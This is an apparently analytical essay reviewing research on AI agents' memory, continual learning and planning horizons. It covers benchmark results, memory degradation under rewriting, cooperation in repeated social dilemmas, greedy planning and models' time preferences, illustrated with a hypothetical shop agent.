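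Claude Code with Opus 5 had the best results, completing 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt and 47.7% with two. With two attempts, it finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across 17 combinations of model and program, the median gain from the second attempt was 5.3 percentage points, and the largest was 13.2, for Sonnet 5. These gains include the effects of both the hint and the extra attempt.

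A single failure ends a task, so the share of tasks still running falls steeply from one assignment to the next. With two attempts, Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. At each later stage it passed between 66% and 85% of the assignments it reached, with no steady decline even though the checklists get longer. Experience from earlier assignments may have made up for the greater difficulty. But the tasks that remained were also the ones it was good at, which would produce the same pattern.

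*Continual Learning Exam* did not include a run with wiped memory, which it identifies as the comparison needed to measure memory's contribution. Its results show how far agents get in connected work when they can keep notes, but not how quickly those notes improve their performance or whether agents began to take more care over records they would need later.

Results differed widely between programs. Six models completed an average of 28.2% of assignments in a program called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in another called OpenClaw, both with two attempts. The two programs manage memory differently, but they may also differ in how they handle tools, context and errors.

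### More records and worse answers

In the signal-extraction arithmetic, an extra record can't lower an ideal agent's expected accuracy, because the agent can always ignore it. Real memory systems don't have this guarantee. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports a test of Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations and stores them for later retrieval. A fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, answered the same 50 questions at intervals as its memory grew. Compared with the same agent with its memory reset, it scored 7.1 points higher after 64 training conversations, 10.4 points lower after 128, and 13.9 points lower after 256.

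The store held only 3,858 of a possible 8,192 tokens. Merging and condensing the entries cut it to about 1,800 tokens, but the final effect was still negative. In this test, useful learning lasted for somewhere between 64 and 128 conversations, after which memory did harm. The test measured the quality of answers. A larger model might have ignored the unhelpful entries.

Cluttered memory is one likely reason. In experiments for *LifeMem* (2026), a system that sorts experience into groups of related tasks, standard memories became disorganised as tasks accumulated. Agents then retrieved irrelevant episodes, and later lessons degraded earlier skills. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) also study how old and new experiences compete at retrieval in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*. *REM* (2026), a paper on coding agents, attributes less of the problem to retrieval. It argues that stored experience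 rarely compounds in practice, and that a memory's value depends on what the agent is doing when it receives it. The same record of a bug might help an agent still looking for the cause and distract one that has already found it.

### A proposed scaling law

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also proposes a law for how performance should improve as memory grows. It covers four resources: the agent's relevant experience, the size of its store, the amount it can read per question, and the computation it spends on writing and maintaining records. Excess error is the error above the level that would remain with unlimited resources. Under the law, it roughly equals the largest of four terms, one for each resource x:

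a × x^(−α),

where a and α are positive numbers that depend on the resource and have to be measured. Only the scarcest resource matters at any moment. Suppose the experience term is 0.4/√E, where E is the amount of experience, and the reading term is fixed at 0.1. Error then falls until E = 16 and stays level after that, however much more the agent experiences. If the reading term were halved to 0.05, experience would help until E = 64.

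The paper derives one exponent from a simple example in which each question needs one stored fact, and the fact ranked i in popularity comes up with frequency proportional to i^(−s), with s above 1. A store that holds the K most popular facts then misses a share of questions roughly proportional to K^(−(s−1)). Halving the misses takes a store twice as large at s = 2 and four times as large at s = 1.5. A shop agent that mostly gets routine questions would therefore need only a small memory, while one that handles many rare problems would keep benefiting as its memory grew.

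The law is a hypothesis, illustrated with curves from invented functions. Some measurements support the idea that resources limit each other. In a test on long conversations, quadrupling the amount of text an agent could read per question improved its score by 0.9 points when its memory store held an eighth of the history, and by 3.8 points when it held everything. The law describes the best possible way of managing a memory, so the decline in the Mem0 test doesn't refute it, but does suggest that an ordinary memory system can fall well short of the best.

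### Learning through the weights

All of the agents above learned through text. Learning through the weights has proved harder to sustain. Researchers can change single facts in a model by editing selected weights. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, one such method, MEMIT, caused catastrophic forgetting after about 1,400 successive edits to a model with six billion parameters. The same method could write 10,000 facts in a single batch. An agent that learned 100 facts a day and wrote each one immediately would reach 1,400 edits in two weeks.

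*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes predicting when new edits will start to overwrite old ones by tracking the ratio of stored information to the capacity of the weights that hold it. At roughly two bits per parameter, a module with ten million parameters would hold about 2.5 megabytes. Interference should stay small below some critical ratio and grow quickly above it. Methods that write to a separate module instead of the main model have lasted longer, with one still working after 3,000 successive edits. No study has tested whether the ratio alone determines the amount of interference.

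Updating a model's weights more often doesn't always make it learn faster. One system performed best on a test of long conversations when it updated its weights after every 4,000 tokens of text, and on another test when it updated them after every 12,000. Updating more or less often gave worse results. These experiments measure whether a model can recall what it was taught, so they are only indirect evidence of how far ahead it plans.

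Training on whole episodes has run into a similar problem. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that existing methods caused agents' abilities to collapse progressively over several rounds of learning. Earlier work had mostly tested a single round.

Combining the channels may avoid some of this. The system in *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) stores new strategies as text so the agent can use them immediately. Less often, it updates the weights using selected episodes, and it retrains on older examples to limit forgetting. The shop agent could likewise keep this week's prices in its notes and be trained on general lessons about suppliers a few times a year.

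### What deployed agents keep

Commercial agents at the end of 2026 learn from use mainly by saving text. Claude Code automatically saves memories and keeps them between sessions. Li and colleagues switched this feature off to keep their trials separate, and they ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that saves nothing for later sessions. They therefore measured what both agents could learn through long context within one continuing session, and did not test the products' long-term memory.

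*Continual Learning Exam* describes Codex and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, as having fixed procedures for storing memories and skills. Skills are reusable instructions for a type of task, such as formatting a company's monthly report. The agent can choose what to keep within those procedures. An agent may therefore remember how to produce the report but not why last month's figures were late, if it judged that detail unimportant.

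The exam ran Claude Code and Codex on ordinary subscriptions, and the weights stayed fixed from one task to the next in all 17 combinations it tested. A user may still get new weights when the developer releases a new model, but those weights don't hold lessons from the user's own episodes the way a saved note does. Saved text also has the advantage that another model can read it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an experiment to measure how well a memory store written by one model works for another.

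Memory can also help an agent gather more evidence. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes a ten-week study of CareCall, a telephone agent that checks on people's health. Over 1,252 calls with 147 people, the agent brought up complaints and events from earlier conversations, which encouraged them to disclose more about their health.

### What a plateau in scores means for the horizon

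Several of these curves rise quickly and then flatten. The theory of accumulated evidence predicts this shape for scores even if the horizon keeps growing. In Gabaix and Laibson's formula, the weight on any single payoff can't rise above 1, so each further signal adds less to it, while the horizon grows in proportion to the number of signals. A developer who watched only decisions about one payoff would see learning slow down, even though the agent was taking increasingly distant payoffs into account.

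A score can also level off because there is nothing left to gain. In PrimordialSoup, a game about chemical reactions, GPT-6 Astra reached the best possible score in all three trials, on average by the third of five episodes. By contrast, the GemForge agent that stopped at 83 points out of 791 still had room to improve. Its horizon would have stopped growing too, because it had no new evidence to help it extend its horizon or raise its score.

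Drift can't explain these plateaus, because the rules of the games stay fixed and the solar system in Outer Wilds returns to the same state at the start of every loop. In a fixed world with good evidence, an agent should keep learning about the rules until little uncertainty remains. When agents level off well before that, the likely causes are too little exploration, conclusions that go beyond the evidence, poor use of records and weak planning. Better models and programs can reduce all of these problems. In a real shop, drift would add to them.

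The theoretical rates also assume that every record brings new information. In *AstronautBench*, the number of correct answers grew by a factor of 1.8 between the first loop and the eighth. Growth proportional to the number of loops would have given a factor of 8, and square-root growth a factor of 2.8. This comparison is rough, because a count of correct answers isn't a horizon and the model may have known some of the answers in advance. But it suggests that eight loops brought much less than eight times as much new evidence as one loop.

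Agents can get through episodes quickly. Claude Code with Opus 5 worked through the 120 tasks of *Continual Learning Exam* in 59 hours of running time, with two attempts at each assignment. But in these benchmarks the agent finds out how it did as soon as it submits its work or the episode ends. If a supplier takes ten days to deliver, an agent must wait ten days for evidence of its reliability, and a customer's loyalty may take a year to show. Placing many orders at once lets the agent learn more from each wait, but it doesn't bring the first result any sooner. Evidence about distant payoffs, which an agent needs most for its horizon to lengthen, will therefore arrive more slowly than the benchmark results suggest.

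## The case that memory adds short-sightedness of its own

When evidence arrives slowly, the agent's horizon still lengthens, only later. Some researchers report a worse problem, in which a longer record makes an agent more likely to choose a small gain today over a larger one later. If they are right, the shop agent with a complete file on its supplier could end a relationship that an agent with a two-day memory would have kept.

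### Cooperation and the length of the record

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with social dilemmas, games in which each player can gain by exploiting the others but everyone does better if all cooperate. The study used seven open-weight models (which anyone can download), from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B. Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. Before each move, an agent saw a record of between 0 and 80 of the latest rounds and wrote out its reasoning. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and set the goal of maximizing the agent's total long-run payoff.

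A 99% chance of continuing works like a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 rounds. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 200 points each per round and two defectors earn 100 each. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 300, and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose an agent's partner would respond to any defection by defecting forever. The agent would then gain 100 points once by defecting and lose 100 in every later round, with 99 later rounds on average. Cooperation is therefore the better choice for any agent with a horizon of more than two rounds.

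In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally. In the Trust Game, each player earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, both get the lower amount, then the player who claimed it gains 2 points and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

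The table gives cooperation rates for some of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the last column, the agents chose without writing out any reasoning.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds | 80 rounds, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% | 25.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
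| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Public Goods Game | 8.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Liu and colleagues class 18 of the 28 combinations as "cursed". The label covers every combination that failed to keep cooperation at about 95% or more, including some in which cooperation hardly changed. Still, cooperation in all 18 was lower with 80 rounds of history than with two. It fell by more than 20 percentage points in 15 of them and by 3 to 12 points in the other three, which all involved Mistral-7B.

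These declines reduced payoffs by different amounts. GPT-OSS-120B's average payoff in the Trust Game halved, from 9.8 points per round to 4.8. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma fell even more steeply than its entry for ten rounds shows, but its payoff fell only from 4.9 to 4.0 because the agents mostly settled on a slightly lower claim.

The left side of the table supports the opposite view of memory. Going from no history to two rounds raised cooperation in all 28 combinations, often from almost nothing. In 23 of them, agents with 80 rounds of history also cooperated more than agents with none, though sometimes only slightly. However, the improvement from the first two rounds has little to do with better estimates of distant payoffs. Remembering one or two rounds lets players reward cooperation and punish defection, so cooperating today can bring a later benefit,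 which is impossible when neither player remembers anything.

The remaining 78 rounds need explaining. An agent that responds to its partner's last move needs only a two-round record and could ignore the rest. Both players also see the same history, so common knowledge of past moves did not prevent the decline.

### Tests of the explanation

Liu and colleagues argue that a long record draws an agent's attention away from the future. To test this, they counted words from two lists in the agents' written reasoning. One list contained forward-looking terms such as "future", "long-term" and "reputation", and the other contained terms for caution and past patterns, such as "risk", "retaliate" and "consistently". With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking terms made up 50.4% of all matches in the ten stable combinations and 34.0% in the 18 declining ones.

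This is weak evidence about the cause. The forward-looking list includes "maintain cooperat" and "mutual benefit", which an agent would use to describe cooperation whatever its reason for cooperating. In a separate, more informative count, GPT-OSS-20B's use of cooperative words fell by 57% between two and 80 rounds, and its use of words for betrayal and danger fell slightly. The agents apparently considered cooperation less without becoming more preoccupied with threats.

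Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the Public Goods Game, chosen for their forward-looking style regardless of the final move. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100% after training. It also rose from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma, though neither game was in the training examples.

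However, about 98% of the reasoning that passed the filter for style ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. A far-sighted agent would eventually stop cooperating with a partner that always defects, while an agent trained to cooperate regardless would continue. Liu and colleagues do not report how the trained model behaves with such a partner.

They also replaced all but the latest two of the 80 rounds in the Trust Game record with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 7% to 97% and Gemma-3-12B's from 10% to 84%, but GPT-OSS-20B's rose only from 3% to 36%. Since the record's length was the same, the decline in cooperation depends on what the record contains.

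All five models tested also cooperated more when their history contained 78 invented rounds followed by two real ones than when it contained only the two real rounds. These agents become more trusting after a long record of good behaviour and less trusting after a long record of bad behaviour, so memory seems to amplify whatever happened early in the game.

Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible, removing it raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, lowered it in four and left seven unchanged. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the Trust Game rose from 7% to 100%. But even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the same game fell from 91% with two rounds visible to 2% with 80, and Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the Public Goods Game with 80 rounds visible. Some models without reasoning seem to repeat one move regardless of the record,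 which shows no foresight whether the move is to cooperate or defect.

### When distrust is reasonable

Refusing to deal with a partner that has a bad record can be a far-sighted response to evidence. If a supplier has cheated on 40 of the last 80 orders, an agent planning for the whole year has more reason to leave than one planning for tomorrow. So cooperation could drop because the agents expected less from their partners, even if they cared about the future as much as before. Liu and colleagues kept the chance of another round at 99% throughout, so their results can't separate this explanation from short-sightedness.

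But permanent distrust is harder to justify in these games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent loses 100 points by cooperating once with a defecting partner. If that move restores cooperation from the next round, the agent gains 100 points in each remaining round, or 9,900 points over the 99 rounds that remain on average. The agent should try this if it thinks the chance of success is above about 1%. Eighty rounds of mutual defection are little evidence about that chance, because neither player tried cooperating during them.

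Gemma-3-12B's reasoning in the Trust Game fits this diagnosis. With two rounds visible, it switched to cooperation in round 3 to break a pattern of defection. With 80 rounds visible, it kept defecting in round 256 because its opponent always did, and it wrote that this secured a steady 4 points. Its opponent was a copy of the same model with the same history, and each agent's defection gave the other more evidence that cooperation was hopeless.

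An experiment with unequal memories also supports this case. When an agent that saw two rounds played the Trust Game against one that saw 80, the agent with the longer record cooperated less in all five models, by 10 to 28 points. In the Public Goods Game, adding agents with long records made groups of GPT-OSS-20B agents much less cooperative. But groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B agents cooperated slightly more when one or two of the three had a long record, and much less when all three did.

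These results fit anchoring better than a shorter horizon, because the agents' behaviour depended heavily on past behaviour that a single offer might have changed. The practical effect is similar, though, since the agents give up a large later gain to avoid a small immediate loss.

All seven models are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might work out that it would lose little by offering to cooperate, but size alone did not prevent the drop in cooperation in the experiment. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma at every history length above zero, but in the other three games it started out more cooperative than GPT-OSS-20B and its cooperation then fell further.

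### Copied precedents

Memory can also lead an agent to repeat its past behavior when it has no partner. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that retrieve records of similar earlier tasks and use them as examples. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

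Copying helps if the precedent was right, but if it was wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and may store the result as a precedent for the next task. Xiong and colleagues compared ways of deciding what to store, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
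|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that another model judges good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new in all three cases, although the difference for network attacks was tiny. The hospital agent did worse with the 2,411 records it ended up with than with its original 100. As a store grows, the agent finds closer matches and copies them more faithfully, so a bad record does more harm.

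After 200 mornings of taking the $40, the shop agent has 200 precedents for taking it again. None was a mistake given what the agent knew that morning, so a filter for errors would keep them all. If the agent copies its old choice instead of reconsidering the problem, it will take the $40 even after it has learned that the supplier is honest. Experience-following would in this way preserve a short horizon after its original cause had gone, although Xiong and colleagues did not test choices between early and late payoffs.

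Memory can also narrow an agent's search within a single project. *Demystify the Role of Memory in Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) studies agents that build machine-learning systems by exploring a tree of possible solutions. Memory made their procedure more stable, but it could also lead them to stop exploring alternatives too early and end up with a worse solution.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

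Many systems ask the model to turn its experiences into general lessons and revise them as new experiences arrive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested how repeated revision affects these lessons. They chose 19 abstract grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then went through the puzzles repeatedly, updating its notes after each one with access to the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of them. When it instead wrote its notes in one pass over the whole set, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes.

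Since the model had correct solutions throughout, bad experience can't explain the loss. Zhang and colleagues traced it to the rewriting by changing what the model could do at each update:

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Adds notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Adds notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
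| Keeps the original records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the old notes while the model wrote new ones raised accuracy from 50% to 70%. The model's earlier conclusions had been distorting how it interpreted new evidence, which is a form of anchoring. Unlike the anchoring in Angeletos and Huo's theory, this kind made the agent less accurate.

The rewritten lessons often lost the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated online shop, one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying, and deleting that routine improved its success rate. If one new supplier took a deposit and vanished, the same process could turn a note about it into a rule never to pay in advance. That rule would exclude every order that takes ten days to arrive, including the honest supplier's.

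More capable agents also declined. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control of their own notes in OpenCode and tested them over 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58% with it, and ended at 48%. The same three scores were 78%, 80% and 68% for GPT-5.5, and 28%, 40% and 18% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Measuring from the peak somewhat exaggerates the drop, because the peak is partly luck. Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished about ten points below theirs.

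### Errors in long contexts

Context length does not seem to explain the agents' failures. When Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points. In the Trust Game, replacing the content of the record restored cooperation even though the record was no shorter.

A model can probably ignore irrelevant padding easily, but Poikarayil and colleagues found that an obsolete fact that answers the question is much harder to ignore. The material in a long context that shortens an agent's horizon most is likely to be old evidence that looks relevant, such as a former owner's late deliveries in a supplier's file, and a larger context window has room for more of it.

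### Overreaction from imprecise memory

The failures so far come from giving old records too much weight. An economic theory of imperfect memory predicts the opposite. Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2024), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, study a forecaster who sees the present perfectly but has only a noisy memory of the past. The forecaster is trying to learn the long-run average of some quantity. Each period's memory follows

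mₜ₊₁ = Λₜsₜ + ωₜ₊₁,

where sₜ combines the previous memory mₜ with today's observation, Λₜ determines what the forecaster tries to preserve, and ωₜ₊₁ is noise. More precise memory costs more. The forecaster chooses what to remember so as to minimize

Σ βᵗ [α × MSEₜ + c(Iₜ)],

where β is a discount factor, MSEₜ is the average squared error in the estimate, α is the importance of accuracy, and c(Iₜ) is the cost of carrying Iₜ units of information from one period to the next.

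In a simplified version of the mug example, average demand never changes, chance gives each day's sales a variance of 9, and the agent starts with no useful prior. An agent with a perfect log gives the hundredth day's sales a weight of 1% in its estimate. If the agent instead keeps only its latest estimate, and storing it overnight adds noise with a variance of 1, the error variance levels off at 2.54 and each new day's sales get a weight of 28%, however long the agent has been trading. Ten extra orders by chance on the hundredth day would raise this agent's estimate by 2.8 orders, compared with 0.1 for the agent with the log.

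Noise in memory thus affects the agent's calculation in the same way as drift in the world, and the agent again stops learning early. But here the world is stable, so the agent reacts too strongly to recent news. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues find that the bias in such beliefs never disappears, and that overreaction is greatest for quantities that persist little from one period to the next. Such an agent may drop a good supplier after one late delivery and never learn what it would have gained by staying.

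*ForecastGym* (2026) compares the forecasts of Gemini 3.8 Flash with market forecasts as news arrives. Without memory, the model overreacted relative to the market, with an average revision 1.24 times the size of the market's. With the benchmark's standard memory, it underreacted, with an average revision 0.76 times the size of the market's. Memory also slightly reduced the error of the model's final forecasts, from a Brier score of 0.230 to 0.218.

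The theory applies to some kinds of agent memory better than others. In the model, only what the forecaster retrieves today can pass into tomorrow's memory, so it makes no difference whether storage or retrieval is imperfect. This describes an agent that rewrites its notes every night and discards the originals, but not one with a complete archive, which can go back to a record it overlooked yesterday.

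### How much better record-keeping can repair

The experiments on rewriting suggest that keeping the originals is an obvious fix. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep, delete or summarize each puzzle record, the agents mostly kept the originals and were about twice as accurate as agents forced to summarize. In a simulated household, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with raw records, and between 58% and 85% with four methods of writing lessons. In *Learn2Play Bench*, raw transcripts did not have such a clear advantage over written lessons for every model. Originals also pile up, so an agent that runs for years will eventually have to summarize or select.

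Selecting which records to keep works well when the agent can check them against the correct answers. For Xiong and colleagues' hospital agent, deleting examples that had repeatedly led to poor results raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. Also deleting rarely used records shrank the store from 1,012 records to 248 without lowering accuracy. But when a language model judged the examples without the correct answers, deleting those it rated poor lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

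In *Holding a Steady Course*, Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026) went further with KEEL, a system that ties each stored lesson to evidence. KEEL gives a claim about how to do something more weight when a later task supports it, and hides the claim when direct evidence contradicts it. On 166 tasks arranged in related sequences, KEEL raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 44.0% to 65.7%, more than twice the gain from the benchmark's own method of storing skills. KEEL also raised the estimated cost per task from $0.19 to $0.80. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate fell from 37.3% to 28.9%, perhaps because the model could not reliably analyse the evidence or apply the lessons.

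The distrust in Liu and colleagues' games needs a different fix, because the records there were accurate. Giving the agent an invented, friendlier history restored cooperation, but it would leave an agent vulnerable to partners that really do cheat. Showing the agent only the last two rounds worked nearly as well in some games, though such an agent can't tell a single lapse from a habit. It might be better to keep the whole record and have the agent estimate what it would gain and lose by offering to cooperate.

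Curation also tends to favor lessons that prove useful quickly. KEEL checks each task as soon as it ends, and the strict filter in Xiong and colleagues' experiments compares each result with a known answer. But a shop agent must wait much longer to learn whether it chose the right supplier or what a loyal customer is worth. If it keeps the notes that have already proved useful and deletes those it rarely consults, it will tend to keep what it knows about daily sales and lose what it was beginning to learn about the long run.

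## The case that the short horizon was never a matter of information

The most sceptical view is that much of the short-sightedness of language-model agents comes from their goals or planning, so better records wouldn't stop the shop agent from taking the $40. The best evidence for this view comes from tasks in which researchers hid nothing from the agent.

### Greedy choices with a complete map

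Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy. In each state s, the agent scores every available action by how good the next step looks, then takes the best one:

π(s) = the action a with the highest r(s, a, T(s, a)),

where T(s, a) is the state that the action leads to and r is the score for that single step. Nothing in the formula depends on what happens afterwards.

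To test such a policy, Wang and colleagues had agents answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link connects two things, such as a film and its director. Harder questions require following more links. The agent's part of the graph always contained a path to the right answer, so the facts it needed were always available.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing a move. Single-step choice follows the formula above. Beam search keeps the eight best partial paths, but still ranks them by the sum of their single-step scores. Lookahead follows each option for two steps before choosing. FLARE, their own method, simulates 16 possible futures up to three steps deep, uses a model to evaluate each path as a whole, and chooses the first move based on those evaluations. It then makes that move and plans again.

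As questions required more steps, accuracy fell quickly with single-step choice and beam search, and more slowly with lookahead. Wang and colleagues also identified traps, which are first moves that score well but lead away from the answer or make the path to it much longer. The last column of the table gives average accuracy on CWQ, the question set with the lowest scores.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error | Correct on CWQ |
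|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The first move mattered most. All methods did equally well when forced to start correctly, and all failed when forced into a trap. The choice of method could also matter more than model size. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much stronger GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons, and came within 0.1 points in the sixth.

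Wang and colleagues also proved that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose neither of two actions gives any reward now, but the one with the lower score leads to a reward of M on the next step. The greedy agent gets nothing, however large M is, while an agent that looks one step further gets M. In the worst case, even an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps misses (H−1)/(k+1) rewards, rounded down, each of the largest possible size. With k = 3 and H = 100, it misses 24.

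These results show how much greedy choice lowers performance, but not how often models choose greedily when nothing forces them to, because the researchers imposed the single-step rule. The models in the main experiments also date from 2024. A model that reasons at length before acting can consider later moves in its own text. In a simulated household, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% of tasks, almost as many as an agent with FLARE (77.8%) and far more than a standard step-by-step agent (61.3%). Greedy choice therefore looks like a weakness that training can largely remove.

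FLARE does benefit from a memory of its own, which stores up to 200 judged paths and reuses a judgement when a new path is similar. Without this store, average accuracy hardly changed (74.6% instead of 74.9%), but the agent used 34,000 tokens instead of 21,000. When the agent without the store was limited to roughly the original number of tokens, its accuracy fell to 72.7%. The store added no new information about the world, but it saved computation that the agent could use for planning.

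### Agents that stop exploring

Greedy agents also collect too little evidence. Researchers often study this with bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options whose average rewards it doesn't know. One good strategy, called UCB, adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for options the agent has rarely tried.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gemma 2 27B had to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values and then act on them. An action counted as optimal if it had the highest value, and as greedy if it was only the best of the options the model had already tried. The experiment illustrates what the paper calls a knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out what it should do and then does something else. A record of the correct values wouldn't close this gap, because the model has just written them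 down.

Training can make exploration worse even as scores improve. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models with seven billion parameters lost less reward on bandit problems after training, but they settled on one option sooner than the original model did, and more often stopped trying the best option too early.

Newer models seem to explore more. *EconEvals* (2025) includes a purchasing task in which agents have 100 periods to discover which supplies work best and are told in the prompt that thorough exploration is critical. OpenAI's o3-mini explored less than its successor o4-mini, which explored less than Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Exploration had no clear relationship with scores, so it may be partly a tendency that differs between models.

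Weak exploration is partly a problem of information and partly a problem of how the agent chooses. If an agent lacks information only because it never tries the honest supplier, another shop's file would help it more than its own.

### How patient models are when they know the payoffs

An agent might also be short-sighted because it cares little about later rewards. *EconEvals* tested this by asking 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The choices implied annual interest rates between 3.8% for GPT-5 mini and 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 5.3%. When the prompt specified an interest rate, the 15 models tested applied it correctly at least 94% of the time. Giving the user a name made almost no difference.

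These rates imply horizons of roughly 26 years for GPT-5 mini and nine years for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even at 11.4% a year, a ten-day wait takes less than 40 cents off the value of $120, so this much impatience can't explain why an agent would take $40 instead. The rates may not reflect impatience at all, since a user who gets $100 today could invest it.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) also found that models discount future rewards less than people do. They fitted the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt) to answers from a standard questionnaire. The models' k was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people, so a reward halves in value after a delay of more than 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people.

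Such answers may not predict what an agent will do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve closely fits GPT-4o's choices, and that such curves fit larger models better. Gabaix and Laibson's theory predicts this shape for an agent with noisy forecasts, but a model could also have learned it from human writing. One model explained its answers this way in a conversation reproduced in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025). It wrote that it had recognized a classic experiment, drawn on research by David Laibson and others, and estimated when a typical person would switch. Models' accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong, but a famous questionnaire is still a risky way to measure an agent's horizon.

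Some models have no regular preference between sooner and later rewards to measure. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew and the delay shrank. A discount factor fitted to such choices would mean little.

Poor reasoning about time can also make a model look too patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In the key cases, there was a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Only leading models such as the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 95–100% of cases.

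The same researchers added a fixed pattern to the activity in one of Qwen3-4B's middle layers, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. The model's apparent horizon changed without any new facts, which supports the sceptical view, at least for one small model.

The evidence suggests that short horizons come more from how agents plan than from their goals. Models usually choose patiently when a question states both payoffs, but an agent may choose greedily when it has to work out the later payoff from a map. This comparison is indirect because the studies used different models and tasks.

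### Why an agent may need both

Defenders of the informational view can reply that planning and information work together. In Gabaix and Laibson's theory, noise comes from the agent's attempts to imagine the future, so careful thinking reduces it just as better evidence does. Gabaix and Laibson cite studies in which people became more patient when they had more time to think or were trained to imagine the future. On this account, people also discount more when they are distracted.

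The shop example shows how the two can interact. Suppose that errors in the agent's planning add to the noise in its evidence, so that

w = prior variance / (prior variance + evidence noise + planning noise).

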